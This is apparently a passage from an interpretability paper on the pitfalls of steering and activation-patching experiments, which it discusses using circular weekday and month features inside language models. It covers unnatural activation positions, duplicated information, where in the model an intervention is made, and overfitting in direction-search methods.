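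In their study of calendar concepts, Engels and colleagues averaged everything outside the circle over 49 prompts, so the result matches none of them, and their sweep reached twice the circle's radius. Feucht and colleagues also steered month questions by adjusting the number circles directly, but had to make the circles ten times their natural size. They suggest that these features alone may not fully override the later computation. Their experiments that moved states between real prompts are therefore better evidence for their account than this steering.

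Unnatural positions are hard to identify by eye. A straight line between Tuesday and Friday passes the centre of a flat ring at a distance of about 22% of the radius. It may be closer to real activations there than it looks, because sentences that are undecided between two days also produce activations well inside the ring. A point on the ring in a two-dimensional plot may be far from every real activation in the other 4,094 dimensions. Measuring the distance to the nearest real activations in the full space would be more informative.

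A second problem is that an activation may contain two copies of the day. Changing one may then have little effect, because the other still supplies the original answer. Replacing the rest of the activation with its average avoids this, but shows only that the circle is sufficient. Testing whether the circle is necessary requires removing it and keeping everything else, as in amnesic probing, which carries the same risk of deleting other information.

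Where the intervention is made matters just as much. On weekday sums, Gupta and colleagues changed the answer about 70% of the time by steering at the day name up to layer 14, but this no longer worked by layer 22. Steering at the last token did nothing until layer 18 and changed the answer 83% of the time by layer 31. A researcher who tried only the day name at layer 22 would have concluded that the ring had no effect.

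Methods that search for directions can also overfit. With eight directions, distributed alignment search fits 32,768 numbers to make the answer change as predicted, so success on the training prompts means little. Feucht and colleagues tested it on separate prompts. They also fitted the number circles using only ordinary addition, then used them to change answers about months, days and hours.

Even swapping parts of two real activations can create a combination that never occurs, such as one prompt's sum alongside traces of another prompt's starting month. To check for this, researchers can swap parts between prompts that share the same value. If replacing August with August from another prompt changes the answer, the swap has disturbed something besides the month.
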